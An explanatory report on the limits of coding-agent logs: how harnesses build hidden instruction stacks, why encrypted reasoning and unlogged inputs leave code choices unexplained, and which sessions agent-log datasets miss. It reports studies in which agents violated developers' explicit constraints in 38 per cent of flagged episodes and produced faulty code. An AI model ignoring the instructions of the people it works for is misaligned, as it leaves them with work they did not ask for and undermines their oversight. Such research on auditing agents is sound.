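# Unobservable inputs in AI coding agents: what full logs leave out

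## What does a coding agent's log record, and what would explain the code?

A coding agent is a language model run in a loop by a program that lets it read files, edit code and run commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two of the best known. A developer describes a task in a sentence or two, and the agent takes a series of small actions before it returns the changed code. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* that by October 2025 between 15 and 19 per cent of projects on GitHub, the most common platform for sharing code, showed traces of coding agents.

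Several of these tools keep very detailed logs. A full log holds every message, action and result that the program showed or stored during a session, which is far more than a human programmer usually leaves behind. Even so, it often doesn't explain the code. An input that shaped the model's output may be missing from the log or recorded in a form the user cannot read. An input may also be recorded in plain text without anyone being able to tell whether it affected the output.

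### The agent loop

A language model only turns text into more text, so a second component, the harness, opens files and starts tests. Robbes and colleagues break the loop between them into four steps. The harness queries the model with the text sequence so far, which at the start is little more than the task. It searches the reply for tool calls, which are structured output such as the word "shell" together with a command. It runs the tools, sometimes after asking the user for permission. Then it appends the reply and the results to the sequence and queries the model again. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

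A model's context is all the text it has before it when it produces an output. A request is the complete message that the harness sends to the model's provider at one step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by Codex engineer Bolin (2026), shows how much of a request the user did not type. Codex sends general instructions and a list of tool definitions. Before the user's first sentence, it also inserts a message about file permissions and network access, any instructions from the user's configuration and project files, and a note of the current folder and shell type. These additions make up the instruction stack. Some of them carry the role label "user", although the user typed none of them in the session.

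OpenAI's server then sets the order of the instructions and tool definitions and adds a system message that the harness never handles. Even a perfect copy of the request is therefore not exactly the text the model received.

Codex resends the whole conversation at every step, with the new items at the end, so the last request contains nearly all of the session. This stops being true when the conversation grows too long and the harness compacts it, replacing the earlier part with a shorter version. Some requests also fall outside the agent's main loop. In *Tracing Claude Code's LLM Traffic*, Sung found that Claude Code asked the model to describe the conversation before starting the main work, and asked it to suggest the user's next prompt after finishing.

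### A small repair, step by step

In this invented example, a developer's billing program fails one test, which expects it to read 03/04/2025 as 3 April. The developer types, "The date test fails. Please fix it." The session takes five requests.

| Step | Model's output | What the harness then does | New entries in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A call to run the date test | Runs it; the program returned 4 March | The developer's sentence, the project's instruction file, the call, the failure message |
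| 2 | A call to search the project for date handling | Finds a month-first format in `dates.py` and a date library, `dateutil`, in `reports.py` | The call, the matching lines |
| 3 | Reasoning, then a call to edit `dates.py` | Writes the change to disk | A one-line summary of the reasoning with a long encrypted string, the call, a confirmation |
| 4 | A call to run the test again | Runs it; the test passes | The call, the result |
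| 5 | A closing message | Stops and shows the message | The message |

Each entry is a line of structured text. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an outside description of the files Claude Code writes, lists the fields that every line carries, among them a time, a folder, a version number and a pointer to the preceding entry. In simplified form, the edit at step 3 might leave this:

```
{"type": "assistant", "uuid": "c41f", "parentUuid": "9be2",
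 "timestamp": "2026-09-14T10:22:41Z",
 "cwd": "/home/ana/billing", "version": "1.8.0", "model": "model-a",
 "tool_use": {"name": "edit", "file": "dates.py",
   "old": "datetime.strptime(text, '%m/%d/%Y')",
   "new": "parser.parse(text, dayfirst=True)"}}
```

The repair works, but a reviewer might well object to it. Swapping two letters in the old line to put the day before the month would have been enough. The agent instead brought in the `dateutil` library, which accepts far more strings as dates. Given only the word "April", it fills in the missing day and year from today's date, where the old code would have reported an error. This could matter in a billing program. Why did the agent choose the library?

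### Where the evidence might be

The reviewer could turn to five kinds of record, which differ in who holds them and in how much of the session they keep.

Claude Code saves an unencrypted file of each session on the developer's own computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, anything that passes through a tool ends up in this file, including file contents and command output. Claude Code deletes these files after 30 days by default, and users can turn them off. Willison (2025), a programmer who had 379 megabytes of them, called them full logs. Two months later, *Same Model, Different Results* (Hodgson, 2025) compared the files with the requests Claude Code was sending and found the files less detailed. Both descriptions are fair, because the files recorded the session as the user experienced it, while the requests contained more. Anthropic narrowed the gap with a release on October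 14, 2026, which added each request's system prompt, tools and parameters to new session files.

Even the parts of a log that look complete need careful reading. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for an open-source tool that reads these files, notes that the reasoning text in them is usually empty. It also notes that the files can hold two versions of a long tool result, with a shorter one inside the message and the command's longer output stored beside it. Establishing what the model read would require knowing which version it received.

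When the agent runs on a platform's servers, the platform keeps the log. GitHub keeps logs for its cloud agents, and anyone can read those from public projects. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLogs*, collected these logs and found that they contain the prompt, reasoning text, every tool call with its result, and the number of tokens (the small units of text that models process) at each step. But the model's name is missing for 25.3 per cent of sessions, and the session record often omits the instruction file or the comment that started the agent. This text is frequently in the log itself, but it may be hard to extract reliably.

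Telemetry is a stream of measurements that the harness sends to a collector chosen by the user or the user's employer. For Claude Code, Anthropic lists three signals: running counts of things like tokens and cost, an event for each prompt, request and tool result, and timed traces that link these together. The stream includes sizes, durations and model names but little content, because by default Claude Code blanks out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. An administrator can turn on the export of whole requests and responses, but the model's reasoning stays blank even then, according to Anthropic's monitoring guide. When Claude Code allows a tool call without asking the user, the event gives the source of the decision only as "config", which could mean project settings, personal rules, company policy or one of several other sources.

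A user can also capture the requests as they are sent. Hodgson did this by routing Claude Code's requests through a relay program on his own machine, which stored each one before passing it on. He found reminders that the harness had added to the conversation and that never appeared on screen. Zechner (2025) wrote a tool, claude-trace, that records every request and its response, and used it to compare what successive versions of Claude Code send. He describes the result as full introspection, which is right for the user's end of the connection. The tool does not reveal anything a provider's server adds after the request arrives or anything the provider encrypts before replying.

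The most public record is the git commit, a saved change in the project's history. It contains the altered lines, a message and an author, and sometimes a line naming the agent as co-author. Robbes and colleagues point out that commits usually lack the initial prompt and any sign of how closely a person supervised the work. In more than 40 per cent of the projects where they found traces of agents, the commits contained none.

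| Record | Who holds it | What it would keep of the date repair |
|---|---|---|
| Local session file | The developer | The entries in the table above, unless deleted or switched off |
| Cloud session log | The platform; everyone, if the project is public | Much the same, had the agent run in the cloud |
| Telemetry | Whoever runs the collector | Five requests, with their durations and token counts; an accepted edit |
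| Captured requests | The developer, if the capture was running | The five requests word for word, hidden additions included |
| Git commit | Everyone with access to the project | The changed lines, perhaps with a co-author line |

### What happened, and why

Richards and colleagues remark that a pull request, the form in which an agent submits its changes for review, cannot show why a session failed, and that answering such questions requires the log. They are right in one sense of "why". The log of the date repair shows that the test failed because the program read the month first, that the agent searched the project before editing anything, and that the test passed afterwards. A full log is very good evidence for facts like these about what happened.

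The reviewer is instead asking what would have had to be different for the agent to make the two-letter change. An answer has to involve runs that never took place, and a log records only the actual run.

Some notation helps to keep the two apart. Write yₜ for the model's output at step t, including its reasoning. Then

yₜ ~ P( · | θ, xₜ, sₜ)  with  xₜ = h(v, Fₜ, Hₜ, Uₜ)

The sign ~ means the output is drawn at random, so the same model may answer the same request differently another time. The distribution P depends on the model's weights θ (the numbers fixed in training), the request xₜ, and the serving settings sₜ. These settings cover everything else on the provider's side that affects the output, such as the system message OpenAI's server adds or how random the draw is. The function h represents the harness building the request. Its inputs are the harness's version v, the files Fₜ on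 disk, the history Hₜ of earlier outputs and tool results, and whatever the user has typed or configured, Uₜ.

The formula includes the version because an upgrade can change the request. On October 27, 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that on several cloud services it sends a shorter system prompt to any model whose name it does not recognise. After upgrading that day, a developer on one of those services could have typed the same sentence into the same project and sent a different request.

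Many processes could have produced the log of a finished session. A process here is one complete way of filling in all the quantities above, along with any encryption keys. An input is *recoverable* if it has the same value in every process consistent with the log. The failure message at step 1 is recoverable, provided the log is accurate. To show that an input is not recoverable, it is enough to find two processes consistent with the log in which the input has different values.

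What counts as recoverable depends on what the reader has besides the log. Codex's source code is public and its standard instructions come bundled with the program, so a reader who knows the version and the model can look up instructions that the log omits, unless the user replaced them. The definition is also strict. A reader may be 95 per cent sure of something that does not count as recoverable, and that is enough for many purposes.

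### Three ways to fall short

An input can be *unrecorded*. Suppose the developer had `requirements.txt`, the project's list of libraries, open in the editor, and this harness noted that in its first request to the model but not in the session file. Hodgson saw Claude Code send the model a note of which file the user had open. The log would be the same with or without the note, so the reviewer would have no reason to suspect that the request mentioned a list of libraries. A captured copy of the request would show whether it did, so an input missing from one record may be recoverable from another.

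An input can be *unreadable*. The reasoning at step 3 came before the edit and became part of the context for everything after it. In Codex's case, the harness receives this reasoning as an encrypted string with a summary, and sends the string back with the next request so that the server can decrypt it. The developer's file therefore contains the reasoning in encrypted form, and someone at the provider with the key could read it. Without the key, the developer can read only the summary, and quite different reasoning could have the same summary. More thorough logging would not help, because the developer would need the provider's permission to read the reasoning.

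An input can also be *inconclusive*: perfectly readable, and still no answer. Say the project's instruction file contains the line "Prefer established libraries to hand-written parsing." The log has that line, and it has the search result from step 2, in which `reports.py` already uses `dateutil`. Either could have tipped the model towards the library. So could a habit from training that owes nothing to this project. What the consistent processes disagree about is the effect of the line, which one can write as a difference:

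P(library | θ, x₃, s₃) − P(library | θ, x₃′, s₃)

Here x₃′ is the request at step 3 with the line removed. The log contains one draw from the first distribution and none from the second, so it can't show how much the line affected the choice of library. If the model picks the library in 70 per cent of runs with the line and 5 per cent without it, the line explains a great deal. It explains very little if the model still picks the library in 65 per cent of runs without it.

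Running the agent again with and without the line could give the two percentages, if the model and its settings were still available. But the results could mislead a reviewer if the line and the search result are each enough to make the agent use the library. Removing only one of them would then change nothing, and a reviewer who tested each separately would conclude that neither mattered.

Suppose the percentages really are 70 and 65. Imagine running the agent a hundred times with the line and a hundred times without it, using the same random draws for both runs in each pair. The agent chooses the library in 70 of the runs with the line and 65 of those without it. It could have chosen the library only because of the line in as few as 5 runs or as many as 35, depending on how the two groups overlap. So if the agent chose the library in this session, the chance that the line made the difference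 is between 7 and 50 per cent. More runs with fresh random draws would not narrow that range.

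## What do collections of agent logs show, and whose work do they miss?

The reviewer of the date repair had only one log. Researchers who want to know how coding agents behave in general need thousands, and several groups have collected them. Each group drew on different developers and published different parts of its data. Some sessions were unlikely to enter any of these collections, and developers did much of their own work where no agent could log it.

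### Where the logs come from

AgentLogs draws on GitHub's public cloud logs, so Richards and colleagues did not need developers to opt in. They began with a list of public projects that had at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark) and found agent tasks in 2.18 per cent of them. The dataset includes sessions that ended in an error or whose changes nobody accepted, but nothing from private projects or from agents on developers' own computers. GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for 98.8 per cent of the recorded runs.

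*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses sessions from volunteer developers who installed Entire, an open-source program that saves a coding agent's logs in the project and links them to commits. From these links, the researchers could work out whether the agent or a person had written each committed line. About 69 per cent of the sessions come from Claude Code. About 16 per cent come from a single project, where Entire's makers develop Entire itself.

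*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 come from an earlier release of SWE-chat. The other 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that exports agent chats as text files into the project folder, where some developers publish them along with their code. Most of these sessions are from agents built into code editors. The SpecStory files do not name the model, and early ones do not name the agent either, so the agent is unknown for 9,114 of the 20,574 sessions.

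*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) published logs from 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. It studies the load that coding agents put on the servers that run the models, for which the wording of a session matters little. To protect privacy, the researchers removed the users' messages and all text going into and out of tools, but kept the length of each piece of text, the times and the token counts.

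The largest set of logs is not public. According to Richards and colleagues, Microsoft researchers analysed 13.5 million Copilot conversations for *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (2026) but published only aggregate figures.

| Collection | Size | What outsiders cannot get from it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentLogs, by Richards and colleagues | 635,886 sessions in 363,624 tasks | Local and private work; the model's name in 25.3 per cent of sessions; the commits |
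| SWE-chat, by Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 sessions with 229,000 prompts | Sessions whose output the developer abandoned; images attached to prompts |
| SpecStory and SWE-chat, by Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions | The raw SpecStory chats, except where the developers' own projects still hold them |
| TraceLab, by Zhu and colleagues | 4,265 sessions with 357,161 model calls | The text of prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs |
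| Microsoft's Copilot study | 13.5 million conversations | Everything but the aggregate figures |

The word "session" has different meanings in different rows. In AgentLogs it means one run of the agent, so a developer who comments on the result and sends the agent back to work starts a second session within the same task. The other collections count a whole conversation as one session. SWE-chat's 18,000 sessions are therefore most fairly compared with the 363,624 tasks in AgentLogs, which are still about twenty times as many.

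Its daily totals need similar care. Code review requests started 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between November 24 and December 8, 2025, but they rarely start sessions at any other time. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded review requests as agent sessions. Counting sessions without checking what started them would show a surge in use that probably never happened.

### What only the logs could show

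Commits don't show an agent's help when the agent wrote none of the code. Baumann and colleagues found that in 25 per cent of their sessions a person wrote every committed line, while the agent explained code, looked for bugs or ran git commands. The most common purpose they could identify was understanding existing code, at 18.2 per cent of prompts. Even in sessions where a person wrote all the committed code, the agent's explanations may have determined how they wrote it.

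The logs also contain plans that never became code. Some agents submit a plan to the user through a special tool call before they start editing. These calls make up only 0.1 per cent of all tool calls in SWE-chat, but they were the agent's last call in 14.7 per cent of the turns that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as developers stopping the agent just as it moves from planning to editing, to redirect it, which would mean that some of the most important decisions in a session concern code that was never written.

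The published part of TraceLab gives the length of the model's inputs and outputs but not their text. At the median, one call to the model involved about 119,000 tokens of earlier conversation, 875 new input tokens and 214 output tokens. Anyone trying to explain that output would have to consider an input more than 500 times as long, which outsiders can't read in the published data.

Logs that include the text can also lack the evidence needed to judge the agent. Tang and colleagues used a language model to search their sessions for misalignment, which they define as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. The first pass produced 29,896 candidates. A second pass kept 16,118, because many of the rest lacked support in the conversation. In some, the agent was blamed based on files or tool results that were not in the log.

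The researchers then had the model assign a cause to each remaining episode, with "cannot determine" as an option. It chose that option in 26.85 per cent of episodes, and in about half of those where the agent had produced faulty code. The causes it did assign are also uncertain. Two researchers who independently labelled the causes of 100 episodes agreed on 65 per cent of them, and the model matched their final labels on 72 per cent. The reason for a fault is often missing from the log, even though the developer's complaint is usually easy to find there. Tang and colleagues suggest that snapshots of the project's state would help.

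### Sessions that never reach a collection

Entire publishes a session's log along with a commit. If a developer throws away everything the agent wrote, there is no commit and the log never reaches SWE-chat. The collection therefore likely contains too few failures.

Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. A language model had rated the success of each captured session from 0 to 100, with a mean of 73.2. Suppose that a fraction *a* of all sessions were abandoned and would have had a mean rating of *m*. The mean for all sessions is then

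(1 − a) × 73.2 + a × m

If abandoned sessions deserved an average rating of zero (*m* = 0), the overall mean would be 65.9 with a tenth of all sessions abandoned, 58.6 with a fifth, and 51.2 with three tenths. Zero is a harsh rating, since a developer may learn something useful from a session and still discard the code. If a fifth were abandoned and deserved an average of 40, the overall mean would be 66.6. Nobody knows the real value of *a*. The published mean is too high if abandoned sessions went worse than saved ones, which seems very likely, but the collection lacks the data needed to calculate by how much.

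A change in who volunteers can also affect the figures. The share of agent-produced code that ended up in commits rose from 44.3 per cent in the April 2026 release to 59.4 per cent by September. Agents may have improved, but over the same months the number of projects rose from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85 to 69 per cent. The two commit figures don't show whether the rise came from better agents or different developers. The September calculation also covers only the 47.7 per cent of sessions whose committed lines the researchers could attribute unambiguously.

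Studies that start from pull requests have their own selection problem, because agents open them at different stages of the work. Robbes and colleagues illustrate this with PRArena, a website that tracks how many of each agent's pull requests developers accept. On October 20, 2025, the rate was 86.6 per cent for Codex and 63.2 per cent for Copilot. Codex users tend to revise in private before opening a pull request, whereas Copilot opens one early and revises it in public. When drafts are excluded, Copilot's rate rises to 93.1 per cent. The apparent gap of 23 points therefore arose largely because Copilot's failed attempts were public and Codex's were private. Claude Code, the agent that Robbes and colleagues found in the most projects, was not on the site because, until shortly before then, its normal workflow did not include pull requests.

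Selection can make agents look worse as well as better. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) covers 7,581 of Copilot's pull requests in 1,602 projects and includes a close reading of 20 of them. Some developers were using Copilot to explore, so they assigned it the same problem several times, and it opened a new pull request each time. If a developer accepts the best of three attempts, two of the three pull requests count as failures even though the task succeeded.

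Richards and colleagues avoid the worst of this by including sessions regardless of outcome, but their data still has gaps. It omits sessions from projects that had disappeared from GitHub or become private by the time of collection. Some of the sessions it includes have no log entries. The paper reports 28,487,431 tool calls and an average of 45.6 per session with a log, which implies that roughly 11,000 sessions have none. That is under 2 per cent of the total, but it could matter to a study of crashes if crashed sessions are more likely to lose their logs.

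AgentLogs is the better starting point for questions about failure if the answers only need to apply to Copilot's cloud agent on public projects. Most of what is known about Claude Code and Codex in daily use comes from people who chose to share their sessions. Tang and colleagues warn that these people are mainly early adopters, and that private projects and work inside companies are underrepresented.

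### Agents that leave no mark on a project

Most software projects have no public session logs, so researchers have to look for traces of agents in the projects themselves. As the previous section mentioned, more than 40 per cent of the projects with such traces had none in their commits. Robbes and colleagues point out that this is hard to interpret. The developers may have set up an agent and hardly used it, or let it write the code and then made the commits themselves. They may also have turned off the line that credits the agent, or told the agent in an instruction file never to credit itself.

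Other projects keep an agent's guidance and configuration files out of the public repository. The files usually sit in the project folder, but a developer can list them in `.gitignore`, which tells git to leave them out of commits. The same study estimates that 20 per cent of projects with such files exclude all of them like this. Because the `.gitignore` file is itself public, a researcher can at least see that something is missing, but has no such clue when a developer keeps the files in a separate repository.

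Sometimes a much better record exists that outsiders cannot open. Pull requests from Codex linked to a detailed trace of the agent's work, including prompts and tool calls, but viewing it required a login on OpenAI's servers.

All this makes estimates of adoption too low by an unknown amount. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) examined 128,018 projects as of February 21, 2026, and estimated that 22.2 to 28.7 per cent had adopted coding agents. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), found that agents had written almost all the code in a large proportion of new projects, and concluded that a significant amount of agent activity was still undetected.

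Missing signatures also distort comparisons between agents and people. Robbes and colleagues found that commits with an agent's signature are larger than those by human developers alone. But the "human" group must contain some commits that an agent wrote without signing. If these are as large as the signed ones, they raise the human group's average, and the real difference is greater than the measured one. If developers mostly removed the signature from very small changes, the measured difference would instead be too large.

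### What the developer did outside the log

Suppose the developer in the date repair dislikes the new library, replaces the line by hand with the two-letter change and commits that. The session log ends with the library version, so a reader who compared it with the commit could see that the line had changed. Neither record would show why, or whether the developer wrote the replacement or got it from a colleague or another AI tool.

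Tang and colleagues could count a misalignment only if the developer mentioned it in the chat. Violations of the developer's explicit constraints appear in 38 per cent of episodes and faulty code in 18 per cent. They caution that people usually object in words when an agent ignores an instruction, but may fix a small coding error in the editor without mentioning it, so faulty code could be a larger share of the real problems than these figures suggest. The endings of episodes are even harder to see, because 90.67 per cent of them have no visible resolution in the conversation. Where the ending was visible, the developer took over the work in 5.52 per cent of cases, which is probably also an undercount because it includes only developers who told the agent what they were doing.

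*FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) records the code as well as the chat to capture more of this. The tool, a VS Code extension, monitors the log that Copilot writes while it works. It saves a snapshot of the code when the log shows that the agent has edited a file or the developer has accepted a suggested completion. Agents often make many edits within seconds, so the tool waits for a pause and stores them together. It keeps the snapshots in a git repository in the background and adds the chat history at the end. A viewer can then colour each character of a file by the snapshot in which it first appeared.

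The researchers tried the tool on 18 computer science students, who spent an hour on a small Python project either alone or in pairs, and got valid data from 16. The pairs worked almost entirely through the agent and hardly edited any code themselves. Of the six students working alone, two wrote code by hand without using completions, two switched between the agent and completions, and one relied on the agent almost exclusively. For half an hour of the sixth student's session, the agent changed files through command-line tools instead of the editor, so the extension missed those edits.

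The extension also keeps no record of completions the developer rejects. It stores an agent's edit as soon as the edit reaches the file, before the developer has reviewed it, so researchers have to infer a later rejection from the next snapshots. Manual edits don't trigger their own snapshot, so if the developer changes a line and the agent then edits the same file, one snapshot can contain both changes. Dick and colleagues plan to save human edits continuously to distinguish them from the agent's.

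Baumann and colleagues approached the same problem by replaying the agent's edits, in order, on the version of each file from before the session and comparing the result with the committed version. They counted any of the agent's lines missing from the commit as deleted. By this method, people deleted 29.8 per cent of the code that agents produced. The method can go wrong when a developer and an agent change a file at the same time, or when a developer moves the agent's code to another file and rewrites it.

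The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand to see how often deleted code survived in some other form. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit. In 4 it came back with few changes, and in another 4 the committed code was somewhat similar to the agent's draft. With a sample of 100, the true share of deletions whose code survived in another form could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 15 per cent. If the sampled deletions were typical in size, even 15 per cent would add only four or five points to the 59.4 per cent of agent code that reached commits. The line counts therefore seem fairly reliable as a measure of whose text survived.

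They are much weaker as a measure of influence. A developer might read the library version of the date repair, notice that it accepts the word "April", and write a stricter parser because of it. The two versions could share no lines, so an audit of the text would class the draft as gone, even though the developer might never have thought about the problem without it.

Some of what shapes the code is never written down. The developer may know that the billing program has to reject incomplete dates because a client once received a wrong invoice. If nobody tells the agent, the log of the repair won't show that the rule exists. Robbes and colleagues describe a study by Kumar and colleagues that observed 19 developers using the coding agent Cursor and found that the main barrier to success was the agent's lack of this kind of project knowledge. Unstated knowledge sometimes becomes visible when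 the agent guesses wrong. Among episodes where an agent had misread the developer's intention, Tang and colleagues traced 44.1 per cent to a gap in the request. One agent, asked for pagination, built a page that keeps loading as the user scrolls, but the developer had wanted separate pages to click through. If the agent had guessed correctly, the log would contain no correction, and a reader could assume that the request had been clear.

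Reading and understanding are the parts of a developer's work that are hardest to record. In March 2026, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2026) observed ten experienced developers as they used Copilot to add features to an unfamiliar golf application with about 67,000 lines of code. They saved the prompts, recorded the screens and sorted every moment of the recordings into one of fourteen activities, such as viewing code or watching the agent work. After each task, the developers explained their process and how their solution worked. Three language models, given the committed code, graded the explanations of the first two tasks for a total of up to 14 points. The researchers used 136 automated tests to check whether the features worked.

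Eight of the ten developers were in the same half of the group for both test results and understanding. Judging the other two by their working code would have misled a reader about what they knew. One passed 112 tests but scored zero for understanding, explaining, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10 for understanding.

The prompts were a poor guide to how much the developers checked for themselves. Those with less understanding asked the agent to verify its work in 21.9 per cent of their prompts, compared with 15.2 per cent for the others. As a group, the five who asked most often also spent the least time running tests on the command line. Someone with only the chat log might take these requests as a sign of a careful developer. Tests that developers run in their own terminal are better evidence of care, but a log could easily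 lack them because they do not pass through the harness.

Qiao and colleagues do not claim that these patterns hold beyond their ten participants, who all used one agent with one model on one application. Some of the differences depend on a single person. Developers who passed more tests spent 5.5 percentage points more of their time watching the agent than those who passed fewer, but leaving out one participant shrinks the gap to 1.1 points. The understanding scores cover only the first two tasks, while the test results cover all six. Screen recordings also do not show attention, since a developer may leave a file open while looking elsewhere or read one carefully without touching the mouse. The researchers combined their evidence by participant and did not match individual prompts to the actions around them, so they cannot say whether something a developer read led to the next request.

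## How much of the model's input comes from the user?

A record of everything the developer typed would cover little of what the model read, because the instruction stack is usually far longer than the task. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026) measured that stack in 1,886 releases of five coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, Alibaba's Qwen Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent from the company Anomaly. They knew of no earlier study that compared these stacks across the agents' release histories.

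### Intercepting the first request

The researchers installed each release in a fresh, isolated container that kept nothing from earlier runs, and started it in an empty folder. They redirected the harness's requests from the provider to a small server of their own. Every release received the same prompt, "I AM THE USER PROMPT", which made the user's words easy to find in the captured text. Some agents begin by asking a model for a session title, so the server answered those requests with a fixed title and waited for the request that started the main work. Of the 1,911 releases, 25 failed before sending that request.

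Hodgson's relay could record a whole session, but Paixão and colleagues wanted only the opening request, which made it practical to test nearly every stable release published before August 25, 2026. The opening request is also the fairest to compare, because the replies and tool results in later requests differ from run to run even when the harness stays the same.

The captures leave out whatever the harness adds later in a session. They also contain no source code or project instructions, because the folder was empty. Redirecting the requests may also have changed some of them, because a harness can check which service it is connected to and change its requests to match, as Claude Code has done on certain cloud services since October 27. A capture is therefore very good evidence of what a release sent under these conditions, but weaker evidence of what a particular developer's copy sent.

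### Inside one request

The request from Claude Code 2.1.243 was 74,078 characters long.

| Part of the request | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tool definitions | 57,346 | 77.4% |
| System prompt | 9,517 | 12.8% |
| Everything else: messages from the harness, settings, syntax | 7,194 | 9.7% |
| The user's prompt | 21 | 0.03% |

The user's share is so small partly because the test prompt was short. If a developer pasted in a 2,000-character bug report, the share would rise to about 2.6 per cent. The share of characters also understates the user's influence, since the user's one sentence normally determines what the whole session is about.

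A tool definition gives the model a tool's name, a description in ordinary language, and the arguments the tool accepts. Some descriptions are very long. The one for Claude Code's Workflow tool has 19,290 characters, about twice as many as the system prompt. It includes an instruction to use the tool only when the user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. The test prompt contained no such request, but the harness still sent the description.

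A published system prompt therefore omits some of an agent's instructions. It would leave out 87 per cent of this request, including rules about how the agent should behave. For example, the instruction to credit Claude in commit messages is in the description of Bash, the tool that runs shell commands. Someone who searched only the system prompt could wrongly conclude that the harness didn't give that instruction.

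The source code helps, but it doesn't directly show what the harness sends. Paixão and colleagues point out that a feature flag or a default setting can decide whether a piece of text goes into the request, and that some text comes from other software packages. Changing one line of code can switch a model to a different prompt file, even though neither prompt file has been edited. The request can also omit rules that the harness enforces itself. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the source code of eight harnesses from about ninety days apart. It found that rules of behaviour were moving from prompt text into configuration, so a rule that disappears from the prompt may still be in force.

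The balance between the parts varies a lot from agent to agent.

| Agent | Releases captured | Tool definitions, share of latest request | Latest request compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 493 | 77.4% | 2.3 times as long |
| Qwen Code | 120 | 72.3% | 4.5 times as long |
| OpenCode | 907 | 63.2% | Almost a quarter shorter |
| Codex | 174 | 40.5% | 7.8 times as long |
| Gemini CLI | 192 | 18.9% | 1.4 times as long |

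### Messages labelled "user"

A message's role label does not reliably show who wrote it. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, like Codex, send some of their own messages under the label "user". These messages contain 60 per cent of the facts that Gemini CLI gives the model about its surroundings, such as the date and the current folder, and 48 per cent of those that Qwen Code gives. Both harnesses also sometimes insert a reply that the model never wrote, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", under the label "assistant".

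In Gemini CLI sessions, the harness adds its own text, including the date, to "user" messages. Counting the words in those messages would therefore overstate how much background developers give their agents. Removing text that recurs word for word across sessions from the same release would probably correct most of the overcount.

### What changes from one release to the next

Claude Code had 494 eligible releases in about eighteen months, or roughly 27 a month. Paixão and colleagues could compare 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases across the five agents. After they masked dates, version numbers and similar values, only 29 per cent of the pairs differed in any instruction or tool definition. For each agent, between 5 and 10 updates account for half of all the characters edited.

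A stack's text can change a lot while its length changes little. Over the whole period, the agents gained 306,176 characters of instruction text and lost 263,685, a net growth of only 42,491. OpenCode changed more thoroughly than most. In June 2025, 87 per cent of its instruction segments (roughly sentences) also appeared in Claude Code. Between September and December, up to 90 per cent appeared in Codex. A study comparing OpenCode's output from June with its output from that autumn would be comparing an agent that worked mostly from Claude Code's instructions with one that worked mostly from Codex's.

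The largest switch in Claude Code lasted one day. Release 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool, ToolSearch, which the model could use to look up the others when it needed them. This cut the request from 77,601 to 20,380 characters. Release 2.1.70 restored the definitions the next day. Suppose a researcher takes one release per month and happens to pick 2.1.69. That month's request would be about a quarter of its usual length, and the model would have to search for a tool before using it, which could change the number of steps in each session. The results would look like a trend in the agent's behaviour, although the configuration had existed for a day. (Since the captures used a redirected address, it is also possible that ordinary users saw something different.)

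The rules on code comments changed more slowly. Claude Code's policy changed five times. The strictest version forbade the model to add any comments unless the user asked for them, and it appears in 186 of the 493 captures, from release 0.2.49 to 1.0.128. Since release 2.1.154, the instructions have asked the model to match the comment density of the surrounding code. If the model follows this instruction, its comments will look more like those of the project's human developers. A researcher comparing code from before and after the change could easily attribute the more human style to a new model instead of the new instructions. Software that identifies AI-written code by its comments might also become less accurate.

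The third example is the instruction to sign commits by adding the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the commit message. It appears in 492 of the 493 Claude Code captures. Researchers used this line to identify Claude Code's work when they built AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by coding agents. OpenCode had a similar instruction in 312 of its 907 captures but dropped it with release 0.4.20 in August 2025, and the captured stacks of the other three agents never specified a marker. Anyone who counted signed commits would probably see OpenCode's activity fall after that August, even if people used it as much as before, and would count the unsigned commits as human work.

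When a log records the harness's version, as Claude Code's session files do, researchers can avoid these problems by grouping sessions by release instead of by month. They can also look up the captured request for an old session's release and recover much of the text that the file omits, if the model and settings were similar. A commit normally doesn't include the harness's version, so researchers who have only the code must guess the release from the date.

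Finding out why the text changed is harder. For the four open-source agents, the researchers traced changes in the stack to 496 pull requests and separate commits. Only 48 per cent of these included a reason for changing the text itself. Another 42 per cent included a reason only for the accompanying software change, such as a new feature. Claude Code's changes can't be traced this way because its source code is private.

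### Does the added text change the results?

Paixão and colleagues recorded what the harnesses sent but did not test its effect. They suggest experiments that vary the captured stacks with the model and task fixed. The nearest existing evidence comes from experiments on harnesses, but most of these experiments change other things along with the instructions.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent. The system prompt and tool definitions come to about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which an agent succeeds if its changes pass the project's tests. Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much results vary by chance.

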